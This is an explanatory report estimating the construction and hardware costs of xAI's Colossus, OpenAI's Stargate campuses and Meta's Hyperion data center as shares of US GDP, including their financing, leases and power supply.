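Colossus 2 gets almost all its electricity from gas turbines at the old power station in Southaven. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines, all temporary, in satellite images from mid-May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Mississippi had approved 41 permanent generators with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity that March, but xAI hadn't installed any. When opponents asked a court to shut down the temporary turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

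The cost estimates don't count this equipment, because the $38 billion rate assumes grid power.

SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and had signed orders for another $925 million of turbines through 2029. Both sites also use large Tesla batteries, worth around $1 billion, to smooth rapid changes in the chips' power draw and to supply backup power. These purchases total about $3.9 billion, or 0.012 percent of GDP. They would raise the November estimate for Colossus 2 by about 8 percent, or slightly less excluding the batteries at Colossus 1.

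xAI rents other turbines, so their cost appears as a yearly expense rather than as capital. The landlord is Stateline Power, a joint venture in which xAI owns 49.9 percent and the turbine company Solaris Energy Infrastructure owns the rest. Solaris includes the venture in its own accounts, which keeps the turbines off SpaceX's balance sheet. They are a real cost of running the cluster all the same, as is the gas they burn.

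Including the turbines and batteries, Colossus 2 cost between $40 billion and $51 billion by late November 2026, or 0.12 to 0.16 percent of GDP, depending on construction costs. The power plant adds less to the total than cheap construction may have saved, so the standard estimate of $47 billion remains a reasonable middle figure.

### The lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a competitor of xAI, agreed to rent about 325,000 chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. SpaceX says the chips are spread across both sites, although some news reports describe the deal as a lease of Colossus 1. Anthropic is renting all of Colossus 1, so about 105,000 of the rented chips are at Colossus 2.

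At the usual rate, the leased capacity cost SpaceX about $21 billion to build. Anthropic's rent is $15 billion a year, or 0.045 percent of GDP. If electricity and staff were free, the rent would cover the capital cost in about 17 months. Over the full term, Anthropic would pay about $44 billion, roughly twice the capital cost.

After the first three months, however, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to about $3.75 billion at any one time, a sixth of the cost of its share of the hardware. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still own the chips and have to find another use for them.

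SpaceX has similar agreements with other customers. Google is to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029, and the start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. If all three customers stayed to the end, they would pay about $80 billion. Yet SiliconANGLE puts contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter at $14.1 billion. That figure is probably lower because the customers have the right to leave, and companies generally exclude revenue that a customer can cancel without a large penalty.

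The cost of Colossus therefore falls first on SpaceX's shareholders and lenders. In March the company took out a $20 billion bridge loan to refinance older debts of xAI and X, and in June it raised $85.7 billion in a share offering, partly to expand its AI infrastructure. Customers repay the investment gradually, for as long as they keep renting. Counting both the price of Colossus and Anthropic's rent in a total for AI spending would count the same machines twice.

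The arrangement may still turn out well for SpaceX. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports AI revenue of $7.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's, partly because of computing leases. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, claims the company earns back its capital in less than a year. Bavto (2026) objects that Johnsen never said whether the calculation includes power equipment, cooling, land and financing. At the usual rate, Google's 110,000 chips would cost about $9 billion and bring in $11 billion a year, so the claim is plausible for that lease before running costs. It doesn't hold for Anthropic's lease, even with xAI's low construction cost.

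The leases also mean that SpaceX doesn't use the whole cluster for one training run. In June, it was training its Grok-5 model at Colossus 2 while other companies used the same site. Anthropic occupies all of Colossus 1, so if SpaceX serves Google from Memphis, Google's chips have to come from Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has 550,000 chips, Anthropic and Google take about 215,000 of them, which leaves at most 335,000 for Grok, the smaller customers and classified work for the US military. The remaining chips and their share of the site represent about $27 billion, or 0.08 percent of GDP.

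This limit isn't permanent. SpaceX says in the filing that it can take capacity back for its own projects, so it could use nearly the whole site for one model after giving Anthropic and Google 90 days' notice. It would then give up more than $2 billion a month in rent.

### One cluster or two

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are about 13 kilometers apart, slightly too far for Epoch AI to normally treat them as one data center. Counting them together or separately changes the share of GDP considerably.

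| What one counts | Cost, late November 2026 | Share of US GDP | Projected cost, early 2027 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | $12.9 billion | 0.039% | $12.9 billion | 0.039% |
| Colossus 2 | $47.3 billion | 0.143% | $58.0 billion | 0.175% |
| Both | $60.2 billion | 0.182% | $70.9 billion | 0.214% |

SpaceX tends to count the two sites together. It claims it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one whose chips can all work together. At the time of that filing, its 1.0-gigawatt figure was the total for both sites. Measured AI reports that fiber-optic cables connect the buildings so that one training job can use chips in several of them, which gives the combined figure some technical basis.

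Colossus 2 alone is the better choice for the one-percent ceiling, because Anthropic has rented every chip at Colossus 1 and a training run across both sites would have to wait until that lease ended. The combined figure is more useful for judging how much one company has put into AI hardware in one place.

Combining the sites also raises the cluster's apparent cost per unit of computing. Because many of its chips are older, Colossus 1 would add 27 percent to the cost of Colossus 2 but only 19 percent to its computing capacity. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, compared with 276,000 at Colossus 1, and provides nearly 50 percent more computing per dollar.

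## Stargate's Abilene site

Stargate is a program of data centers for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its first site is the campus in Abilene, Texas. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion in the United States over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. That September, a joint statement from OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank referred to a commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts of power (SoftBank, 2025).

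Spread evenly over four years, the programme's budget comes to $125 billion a year, or 0.38 percent of GDP, slightly less than the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. The Abilene site's estimated capital cost is $31.2 billion, or 0.094 percent of GDP. Quoting the programme's full budget as the price of the cluster therefore overstates the cluster's cost sixteenfold and puts it at about 1.5 percent of GDP, above the one-percent line.

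### Eight identical buildings

Abilene is easier to price than most campuses because it consists of eight nearly identical buildings, each with 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a date and a cost for each stage.

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Estimated capital cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion | 0.012% |
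| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion | 0.024% |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion | 0.047% |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion | 0.071% |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | 0.094% |

Epoch AI almost doubled the site's recorded cost in its database within a week. On October 28 it raised its figures for the site from 421 megawatts and $15.9 billion to 618 megawatts and $23.4 billion. Four days later it raised them again, to 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion.

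The October change corrected the database seven weeks after Oracle told investors, on September 10, that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 megawatts. The November change is a forecast based on the pace of construction. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Building 3 opened.

That forecast could be somewhat early, as earlier ones were. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, counted four buildings as operational, but the 200 megawatts that Oracle reported five days later amount to only two. Epoch AI then moved the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to May. In June, The Next Web reported that Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the campus, which is still less than four full buildings. If the last two buildings were not yet working in November, the operating part cost $23.4 billion.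 The delay would affect when the site reaches its final cost more than it would affect the amount.

The total also looks like a budget that the builders kept to almost exactly, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* had projected $32 billion for construction and equipment in 2025. But both numbers come from Epoch AI's flat rate, in its old and new units, rather than from invoices:

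2025: 723 MW of server power × $44 billion per gigawatt ≈ $31.8 billion

2026: 824 MW of IT power × $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ $31.3 billion

The agreement shows that eight buildings were still planned. Checking the price requires knowing how much the companies involved have borrowed and spent.

### Who pays for what

OpenAI uses the cluster but owns neither the buildings nor the chips. Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centers, developed the campus in a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. The venture leases the buildings to Oracle, which fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI.

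The venture raised its money in two rounds. The first was a $3.4 billion joint venture for the initial 206 megawatts, with a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas* puts the second round, for the other six buildings, at $11.6 billion. That round included a $7.1 billion construction loan from lenders led by JPMorgan, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

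The rounds total $15 billion. The two loans add up to $9.4 billion, although press reports quoted by Siegler put them at $9.6 billion and the cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl at about $5 billion. Debt therefore paid for a little under two thirds of the buildings.

Lenders accept this much debt on a single project because of the tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, explains that a long lease to a company with a good credit rating gives lenders a predictable income. An AI developer with large losses can't offer that security, so it relies on the credit of the cloud company that leases the building; here, Oracle would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying.

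Oracle has had to raise a lot of money for its part. The Next Web reports that it took on $43 billion of debt and sold $5 billion of shares in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, and planned to raise another $40 billion the following year. In the next quarter, Oracle's capital spending on all its sites was $28.45 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Customer prepayments reduced the net outlay to $17.97 billion, so customers covered more than a third in advance. Some customers also supply their own hardware. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, but part of the cash for them may have come from customers.

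OpenAI pays for the site through a cloud contract with Oracle, which Fortune (2025) reports is worth more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 gigawatts. That averages $60 billion a year, or 0.18 percent of GDP. At the same rate, OpenAI would pay about $16 billion a year for Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. This is half the site's estimated capital cost, while Anthropic's annual rent at Colossus is about 70 percent of the estimated capital cost of the capacity it uses. As with Anthropic's rent, adding these payments to the cost of the sites would count much of the money twice.

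Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said on the September call that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. At most six buildings were in use by then, so the part of the training done there used a cluster that cost an estimated $23.4 billion at most, or 0.07 percent of GDP.

### The $40 billion chip order

In 2025 TechSpot reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Abilene. Adding $15 billion for the buildings would bring the site's cost to about $55 billion, 76% more than the $31.2 billion estimate.

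At Epoch AI's rate, construction would cost $9.9 billion, about $5 billion less than the joint venture raised. The Information, as quoted by Siegler, reported that the eight buildings cost $1.4 billion each, or $11.2 billion in total, which is fairly close to that estimate. Much of the other $4 billion raised probably went into power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe obtained a permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant at the site, and the standard rate excludes such plants. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. At that rate, 824 megawatts would cost $15.8 billion, close to the sum the venture raised.

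The chips account for the rest of the gap, nearly $19 billion. Press reports put the order at 400,000 chips, which is right for Abilene. Epoch AI's figures imply 50,400 chips per building, or 403,200 in total. Oracle reported delivering 131,000 chips to the site between June and August 2026, while the delivered share of the campus rose from 42 to 75 percent. If those chips are 33 percent of the total, the total is about 397,000.

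The $40 billion price is harder to believe, because it works out to $100,000 for each of the 400,000 chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts a 72-chip rack at about $4 million, or $56,000 per chip. At that price, Abilene's 5,600 racks would cost $22.4 billion, close to Epoch AI's $21.4 billion for all the site's hardware. Adding the other computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's model brings the total to about $27 billion.

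A mix-up over what counts as a chip could explain the difference. Nvidia combines two Blackwell processors and one CPU in a GB200 superchip, and a rack contains 36 superchips. At $4 million per rack, a superchip costs about $111,000, so 400,000 would cost $44 billion. That is close to the reported order, but it would mean 800,000 Blackwell processors, twice as many as Abilene holds. Either the order also covered other sites, or someone multiplied the number of processors by the price of a superchip.

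Nvidia's figures give the $40 billion order some support. Huang put the company's Blackwell sales at about $30 billion per gigawatt, which would be $36 billion for Abilene if he meant facility power. But a total that high would still mean racks cost over $6 million each, so the order is probably a poor guide to what Oracle has installed there.

| Basis of the estimate | Buildings and power | Chips and other hardware | Total | Share of US GDP |
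|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate | $10 billion | $21 billion | $31 billion | 0.09% |
| Money raised for the buildings, plus Epoch AI's hardware price | $15 billion | $21 billion | $36 billion | 0.11% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh's model, scaled to 824 MW of IT power | $13 billion | $28 billion | $41 billion | 0.12% |
| Money raised for the buildings, plus the reported order | $15 billion | $40 billion | $55 billion | 0.17% |

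Van Nieuwerburgh's model starts from an $8.2 billion campus with 200 megawatts of facility power, of which 167 megawatts is IT power. This is $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 29 percent more than Epoch AI's rate. Abilene most likely costs between $36 billion and $41 billion, because investors and lenders actually committed the $15 billion. The highest total is a sixth of one percent of GDP.

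### The other US sites

Six more Stargate campuses were under construction in April 2026, and none had any working capacity. The next table gives their costs, calculated at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. For Port Washington, Saline Township and Lordstown, IT power is Epoch AI's figure for facility power divided by 1.4, a ratio that also matches Epoch AI's figures for Milam County.

| Site | Facility power | IT power | Owner of the chips | Cost at the standard rate | Share of US GDP |
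|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.82 GW | Oracle | $31 billion | 0.09% |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 1.4 GW | Oracle | $53 billion | 0.16% |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | 1.75 GW | Oracle | $67 billion | 0.20% |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.86 GW | SoftBank | $33 billion | 0.10% |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 0.93 GW | Oracle | $35 billion | 0.11% |
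| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 1.0 GW | Oracle | $38 billion | 0.11% |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | under 0.22 GW | SoftBank | under $9 billion | under 0.03% |

The seven sites come to about $265 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP, which is only a little over half the programme's budget. Price explains the difference, not a shortage of sites, since the seven would have nearly 10 gigawatts of facility power. Most of the campuses will open with Vera Rubin or later chips, for which $53 billion per gigawatt seems likelier. At that price, the total rises to about $355 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP. The budget implies $50 billion per gigawatt, which is plausible if the gigawatts are facility power, since Bernstein estimated $47 billion per gigawatt for a Vera Rubin site on the same basis.

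New Mexico is the largest of the seven. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 1,750 megawatts of IT power there in 2028, the third-highest planned capacity of any site it tracks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* forecasts computing capacity equal to 5.1 million H100s by the end of that year, five times what Abilene has, using about twice the power.

Opening the campus on time depends on its gas supply. Its developers plan to generate 2.45 gigawatts with fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. Cleanview reports that the state's Land Office blocked the gas pipeline in March 2026, and that further objections could delay the project by years. In July the Russian technology site ServerNews cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of a one- or two-year delay. That delay would move the opening from 2028 to 2029 or 2030, after the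 programme's four years have ended.

Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian-language news item *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*, puts the site's cost at $165 billion, or half a percent of GDP, which is far higher than the figure in the table. That would be $94 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $67 billion per gigawatt of facility power, more than even Huang's $60 billion. The $165 billion looks more like a limit on what the developers may spend over many years, perhaps including replacement chips, than the cost of opening the campus.

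The other sites have fewer known obstacles but are mostly at an early stage. In Shackelford County, next to Abilene, the developer Vantage expected to hand over its first building in late 2026, and Oracle calls the campus its next gigawatt-scale site. In Milam County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a cost of $32.5 billion and full operation at the end of 2028, partly because Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early completion. Satellite images from the winter and spring showed only foundation work in Wisconsin and Michigan. The Lordstown site is mainly a server factory, and the town has banned future data centers.

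### What has become of the $500 billion

By September 2025 the partners had announced plans for nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, including projects with the cloud company CoreWeave. They expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On*, Particle.news' summary of press reports, says OpenAI reached only about 7.5 gigawatts. It also says the joint venture announced in January had no staff, after months of argument over who would own and control the data centers. Stargate became a label for separate deals, with different owners and lenders at each site.

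The largest of those deals is Oracle's contract with OpenAI for more than $300 billion, equal to three fifths of the announced budget. The contract commits OpenAI to buying computing, whereas the budget was a plan to build infrastructure. Oracle must first raise the capital, and OpenAI must earn or raise enough to pay Oracle over the five years.

Much less money has gone into working machines. Nearly two years into the four-year plan, Abilene's $31 billion to $41 billion is 6 to 8 percent of the $500 billion total and well under half of the $100 billion that was to be deployed immediately. Actual spending must be higher, because it also includes land, buildings and equipment at six unfinished sites. Chips are the largest expense and are installed last, so a campus can be nearly complete with most of its budget unspent.

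In March 2026 OpenAI cancelled a planned expansion at Abilene and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Fortune had reported in 2025 that the expansion would add 600 megawatts. According to later figures from Epoch AI, it would have raised the campus's facility power from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. At the standard rate, a site of that size would cost about $24 billion, or 0.07 percent of GDP, which OpenAI may still spend at other locations.

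Those plans have since exceeded the original budget. In July 2026 OpenAI signed a power agreement for a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia. The Chinese-language article *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元* (李) puts the campus's cost at more than $30 billion. That is less than $10 billion per gigawatt, which can only cover the buildings and power equipment. The article also says OpenAI has raised its forecast of future cloud spending to $750 billion, or 2.3 percent of a year's GDP.

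A much larger project in Pike County, Ohio, followed a month later. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI has secured up to about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028, and that Nvidia will back the first phase with as much as $105 billion. Even at $60 billion per gigawatt, 800 megawatts would cost $48 billion, so either the first phase must be larger than 800 megawatts or the backing must cover more than construction. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a 10-gigawatt version. It would cost as much as the budget announced for all of Stargate, and OpenAI has firm dates for less than a tenth of its capacity.

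## Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana

Meta is building Hyperion, a campus with a planned 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, on former farmland in Richland Parish, in northeastern Louisiana. Including chips, it would cost about $250 billion, or 0.76 percent of US GDP, which is at least six times the likely cost of Abilene. No other campus this far into construction has a reported price so close to one percent of GDP.

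The $250 billion is a planned cost. No part of Hyperion was operating in September 2026, and the visible construction is for a first phase of about 2 gigawatts.

### From $10 billion to $250 billion

The highest published cost for Hyperion is 25 times the lowest, mainly because some figures include the computers and others do not. Meta has also enlarged the plan since 2024, which explains some of the difference.

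| Date | Price | What it covers | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $10 billion | A data center of 4 million square feet, with no breakdown | 0.03% |
| August 2025 | $50 billion | Not stated | 0.15% |
| October 2025 | $27 billion | Buildings and long-lived equipment for about 2 GW | 0.08% |
| May 2026 | over $200 billion | Not stated, but probably 5 GW with chips | 0.60% |
| July 2026 | over $50 billion | 5 GW without chips | 0.15% |
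| July 2026 | $250 billion | 5 GW with chips | 0.76% |

The $10 billion figure comes from *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, a press release from Louisiana Economic Development, the state's business agency. That sum can't have included AI hardware at anything near the present scale, because it pays for only about 260 megawatts at the standard $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

President Trump gave the $50 billion figure at a cabinet meeting in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Louisiana Data Center to Cost $50 Billion, Trump Says* (2025). He held up a graphic showing the campus laid over Manhattan and said it came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It isn't clear what the figure included. The buildings of the first phase cost about half as much, and the same buildings full of chips would cost more.

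Two months later, Meta (2025) gave a price of $27 billion and, unlike the earlier price, it was defined as the total development cost of the buildings and the "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". That description excludes servers because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

In May 2026, The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* put the projected cost at more than $200 billion without saying what that covered. For 5 gigawatts, that is about $40 billion per gigawatt, close to the standard rate for a fully equipped site, so the figure almost certainly includes chips.

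On July 13, 2026, Meta (2026) announced the expansion to 5 gigawatts as an investment of more than $50 billion. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the same day that the $50 billion excludes chips, and that adding them and "certain related items" brings the price to $250 billion. Meta's announcement doesn't include that total.

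Lake (2026), in *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*, reports that the cost quintupled in less than two years. Roughly half of that increase came from a larger campus. The planned floor area grew two and a half times, from 4 million to nearly 10 million square feet, and the price per square foot doubled from $2,500 to about $5,000.

The $50 billion is probably the total price of the buildings, including the original $10 billion. WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026) treats it that way, and the head of Louisiana Economic Development also spoke of a fivefold increase. A heading in the agency's *Meta Data Center in Louisiana* calls it an "additional" $50 billion, but the text below the heading doesn't.

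The $50 billion total is surprisingly low. If the first 2 gigawatts cost $27 billion without computers, only $23 billion is left for the other 3 gigawatts. That is less than $8 billion per gigawatt, compared with $13.5 billion for the first phase, and according to WRKF, the new money also has to pay for power infrastructure. Meta said "more than" $50 billion, and the final figure may be much higher. Even if the $250 billion left out the first $27 billion, the campus would cost $277 billion, or 0.84 percent of GDP, still below the line.

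### $50 billion per gigawatt

Dividing the price by the planned capacity gives:

$250 billion ÷ 5 GW = $50 billion per gigawatt

Epoch AI's standard rate would put 5 gigawatts of IT power at $190 billion, or 0.57 percent of GDP. The $60 billion difference is entirely in the hardware:

| | Hyperion, from the $50 billion and $250 billion figures | Epoch AI's standard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, land and power equipment | $10 billion per GW | $12 billion per GW |
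| Chips and related hardware | $40 billion per GW | $26 billion per GW |
| Total | $50 billion per GW | $38 billion per GW |

The $40 billion for hardware matches Nvidia's figure for its sales per gigawatt of Vera Rubin. That makes the Bloomberg total only slightly more believable, because nobody outside Meta knows which chips the campus will use, and much of it will open after Vera Rubin has successors. Deutscher also expects Meta to install some chips of its own design, which should cost less. Adjusting the standard rate for Vera Rubin prices gave about $53 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $50 billion is reasonable for a site that opens in 2028 or later.

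All of this assumes that the 5 gigawatts is IT power. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives "5 gigawatts of IT capacity", and Meta's phrase is "compute capacity". The power supply is consistent with this. At a typical overhead of 20 percent, the whole site would need 6 gigawatts, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta will pay for ten gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of 7.5 gigawatts. The Next Web gives another 2.5 gigawatts for cooling and other support systems. That overhead of 50 percent would be unusually high, and the figure may simply be the capacity of the gas plants minus the 5 gigawatts of IT power.

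The figure of $50 billion per gigawatt may be too low. Press reports give the first phase 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, but Epoch AI estimates its IT power at only 1.63 gigawatts, so the 2 gigawatts looks more like facility power. If Meta counts the full campus the same way, its IT power will be about 4 gigawatts and the price will be about $63 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The planned floor area also fits this reading, because it grows from the first phase to the full campus by almost the same factor as the gigawatts. The state's wording is more specific than any of this evidence, so $50 billion is still the better figure. The share of GDP is 0.76 percent in both cases.

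### The first phase

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on September 21, 2026, projects 1,632 megawatts of IT power in the first quarter of 2028 at a capital cost of $61.8 billion. That is 0.19 percent of GDP, slightly more than the share projected for Colossus 2 in early 2027.

Meta began clearing the land in December 2024 and was laying foundations in October 2025. By April 2026 the first two buildings had roofs and most of their cooling equipment, and workers were roofing two more. Epoch AI expected the substations for a 1.8-gigawatt load to be ready by December 2026, but expected that the data center would not yet be operating.

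The opening date may be too early. Epoch AI takes it from a Meta blog post and assumes that the whole phase opens together. But Meta's leases on the buildings start in 2029, once construction is complete. A spokesperson also told Quartz (2026) that the project should reach 2 gigawatts by 2030. Perhaps the first buildings will open in 2028 and the rest over the next year or two.

The cost estimate is probably too low as well. At the standard rate of $12 billion per gigawatt, construction of this phase would cost about $20 billion, but Meta and its partner have budgeted $27 billion. The hardware estimate is probably also too low. Epoch AI projects computing capacity equal to 4.1 million H100s, more than twice as much per megawatt as at Colossus 2. It therefore expects much newer chips, but prices them at the same rate per watt as today's.

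| Basis of the estimate | Buildings and long-lived equipment | Computers | Total | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's standard rate | $20 billion | $42 billion | $62 billion | 0.19% |
| Actual building budget, standard hardware price | $27 billion | $42 billion | $69 billion | 0.21% |
| Actual building budget, hardware at $40 billion per GW | $27 billion | $65 billion | $92 billion | 0.28% |

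The true cost most likely lies between the last two totals. How close it comes to $92 billion depends on chip prices in 2027 and 2028 and on how many of the chips are Meta's own.

### Whether the full 5 gigawatts will be in one place

Meta says Hyperion will have 5 gigawatts when complete, but in its September update Epoch AI reported no concrete evidence so far that the Holly Ridge site alone will reach that capacity. If Meta put the remaining 3 gigawatts somewhere else, the $250 billion would be the price of a program, like Stargate's $500 billion, not a single cluster.

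The state's July release, by contrast, describes Hyperion as one campus of nearly 10 million square feet and calls it Meta's largest AI training cluster. *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, a Chinese-language news report by 李, says Meta also bought about 1,400 acres of farmland on the western side of the site earlier in 2026. *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl* (Goldman, 2026) says the enlarged site will be four times the size of Central Park. Buildings on adjoining land would count as one site under Epoch AI's usual rule.

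The power agreement shows that Meta is serious about expanding, since the ten gas plants would increase Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30 percent. It is weaker evidence of where Meta will expand, because the utility, Entergy, also plans about 240 miles of high-voltage lines that could carry electricity to a second site.

Location therefore seems a smaller risk than Meta not building the rest at all. The company has land, a power agreement and a public commitment to the governor, but its spokesperson told Quartz there was no timeline for the full 5 gigawatts. If Meta stopped after the first phase, Hyperion would cost 0.2 to 0.3 percent of GDP, less than a third of the one-percent threshold.

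### How Meta and Blue Owl finance the buildings

Meta chose to share ownership of the campus with Blue Owl Capital, the investment firm that also helped finance Abilene, though it could have borrowed the $27 billion for the first phase itself. In October 2025 they formed a joint venture, with funds managed by Blue Owl holding 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. Each side pays its share of the development costs, about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

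Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings to the venture. The Blue Owl funds initially put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta $3 billion.

Most of Blue Owl's money is borrowed. It holds its stake through Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle (a company created to own one project and borrow against it). Beignet issued $27.3 billion of notes for a 2.064-gigawatt campus, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). The notes pay 6.58 percent a year and fall due in 2049. The bond manager PIMCO was a leading buyer, and The Next Web reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. The financing also includes about $2.5 billion of equity, for a total of almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025).

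The $27.3 billion of notes is close to the $27 billion cost of the buildings only by coincidence. Beignet owes only $21.6 billion toward construction, about $8 billion less than it raised. Interest probably explains most of the gap. The notes cost $1.8 billion a year, and Meta pays no rent until 2029, so Beignet needs roughly $6 billion to $7 billion to pay its lenders until then.

**Short leases and a long guarantee**

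Meta will rent the buildings from the venture. In its quarterly report for March 2026, Meta puts its initial lease commitment at $12.31 billion. Each lease runs for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The rent averages $3.1 billion a year, or less than 0.01 percent of GDP.

Four years of rent, totaling $12.31 billion, would not repay the lenders. Beignet's 80 percent share is just under $10 billion, and about $7 billion of that would go to interest. If Meta left in 2033, Beignet would still owe most of the $27.3 billion and would own 80 percent of a very large data center with no tenant in rural Louisiana.

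Meta dealt with this risk by guaranteeing the value of the buildings for the first 16 years of operation. The guarantee sets a threshold for each building that falls over time. The thresholds initially total about $28 billion. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it pays the difference between the threshold and what the building is then worth. For example, if Meta left when the thresholds totaled $24 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion, it would owe the venture $9 billion.

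Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this promise fueled a bidding war for the debt. The Information lists it among the reasons S&P rated the notes A+, one notch below Meta, although S&P's analysts considered the project risky on its own.

**Whose debt it is**

Meta keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet. The accounting treatment depends on who has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's results. Meta decided that those activities were finding new tenants for the campus and selling buildings, and that it didn't control them. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but marked it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) asks how a project can be off the balance sheet when Meta could lose almost $46 billion on it.

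That maximum loss was $45.99 billion in March 2026, or 0.14 percent of GDP. It combines Meta's $2.4 billion stake, the $12.3 billion of rent, the $28 billion guarantee and about $3.3 billion that Meta still has to contribute. It exceeds the cost of the buildings because Meta could pay four years of rent and then still owe the full guarantee, though only if the campus became worthless.

Rating agencies disagree about how to treat such deals. IFR reports that S&P attaches no value to the guarantee when it counts Meta's debts. Moody's has criticized the large cloud companies' disclosures because they may not show the companies' full liabilities. Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable.

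Keeping the debt separate adds to the interest. A blog post by findvalue23, in *Study*, compares the 6.58 percent on the notes with 5.44 percent on Meta's own bonds due in 2053. The post rounds the gap to one percentage point and estimates the extra interest at about $6.5 billion over 24 years. That is nearly a quarter of the cost of the buildings, and none of the published prices for Hyperion include it.

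A comparison with GDP doesn't depend on whose accounts hold the debt, since the buildings use the same steel and labor either way. But estimating AI investment by adding up companies' reported capital spending would miss most of the $21.6 billion that Blue Owl's funds are paying.

### What the financing shows about costs

The $27 billion is one of the firmest construction figures for any large AI site. Investors committed money based on it, an engineering firm reviewed the project for the deal, and Meta must pay any overrun beyond 105 percent of the budget, according to findvalue23. The $27 billion works out to $13 billion per gigawatt for the 2.064-gigawatt campus, or $16.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power if Epoch AI's figure of 1,632 megawatts is right.

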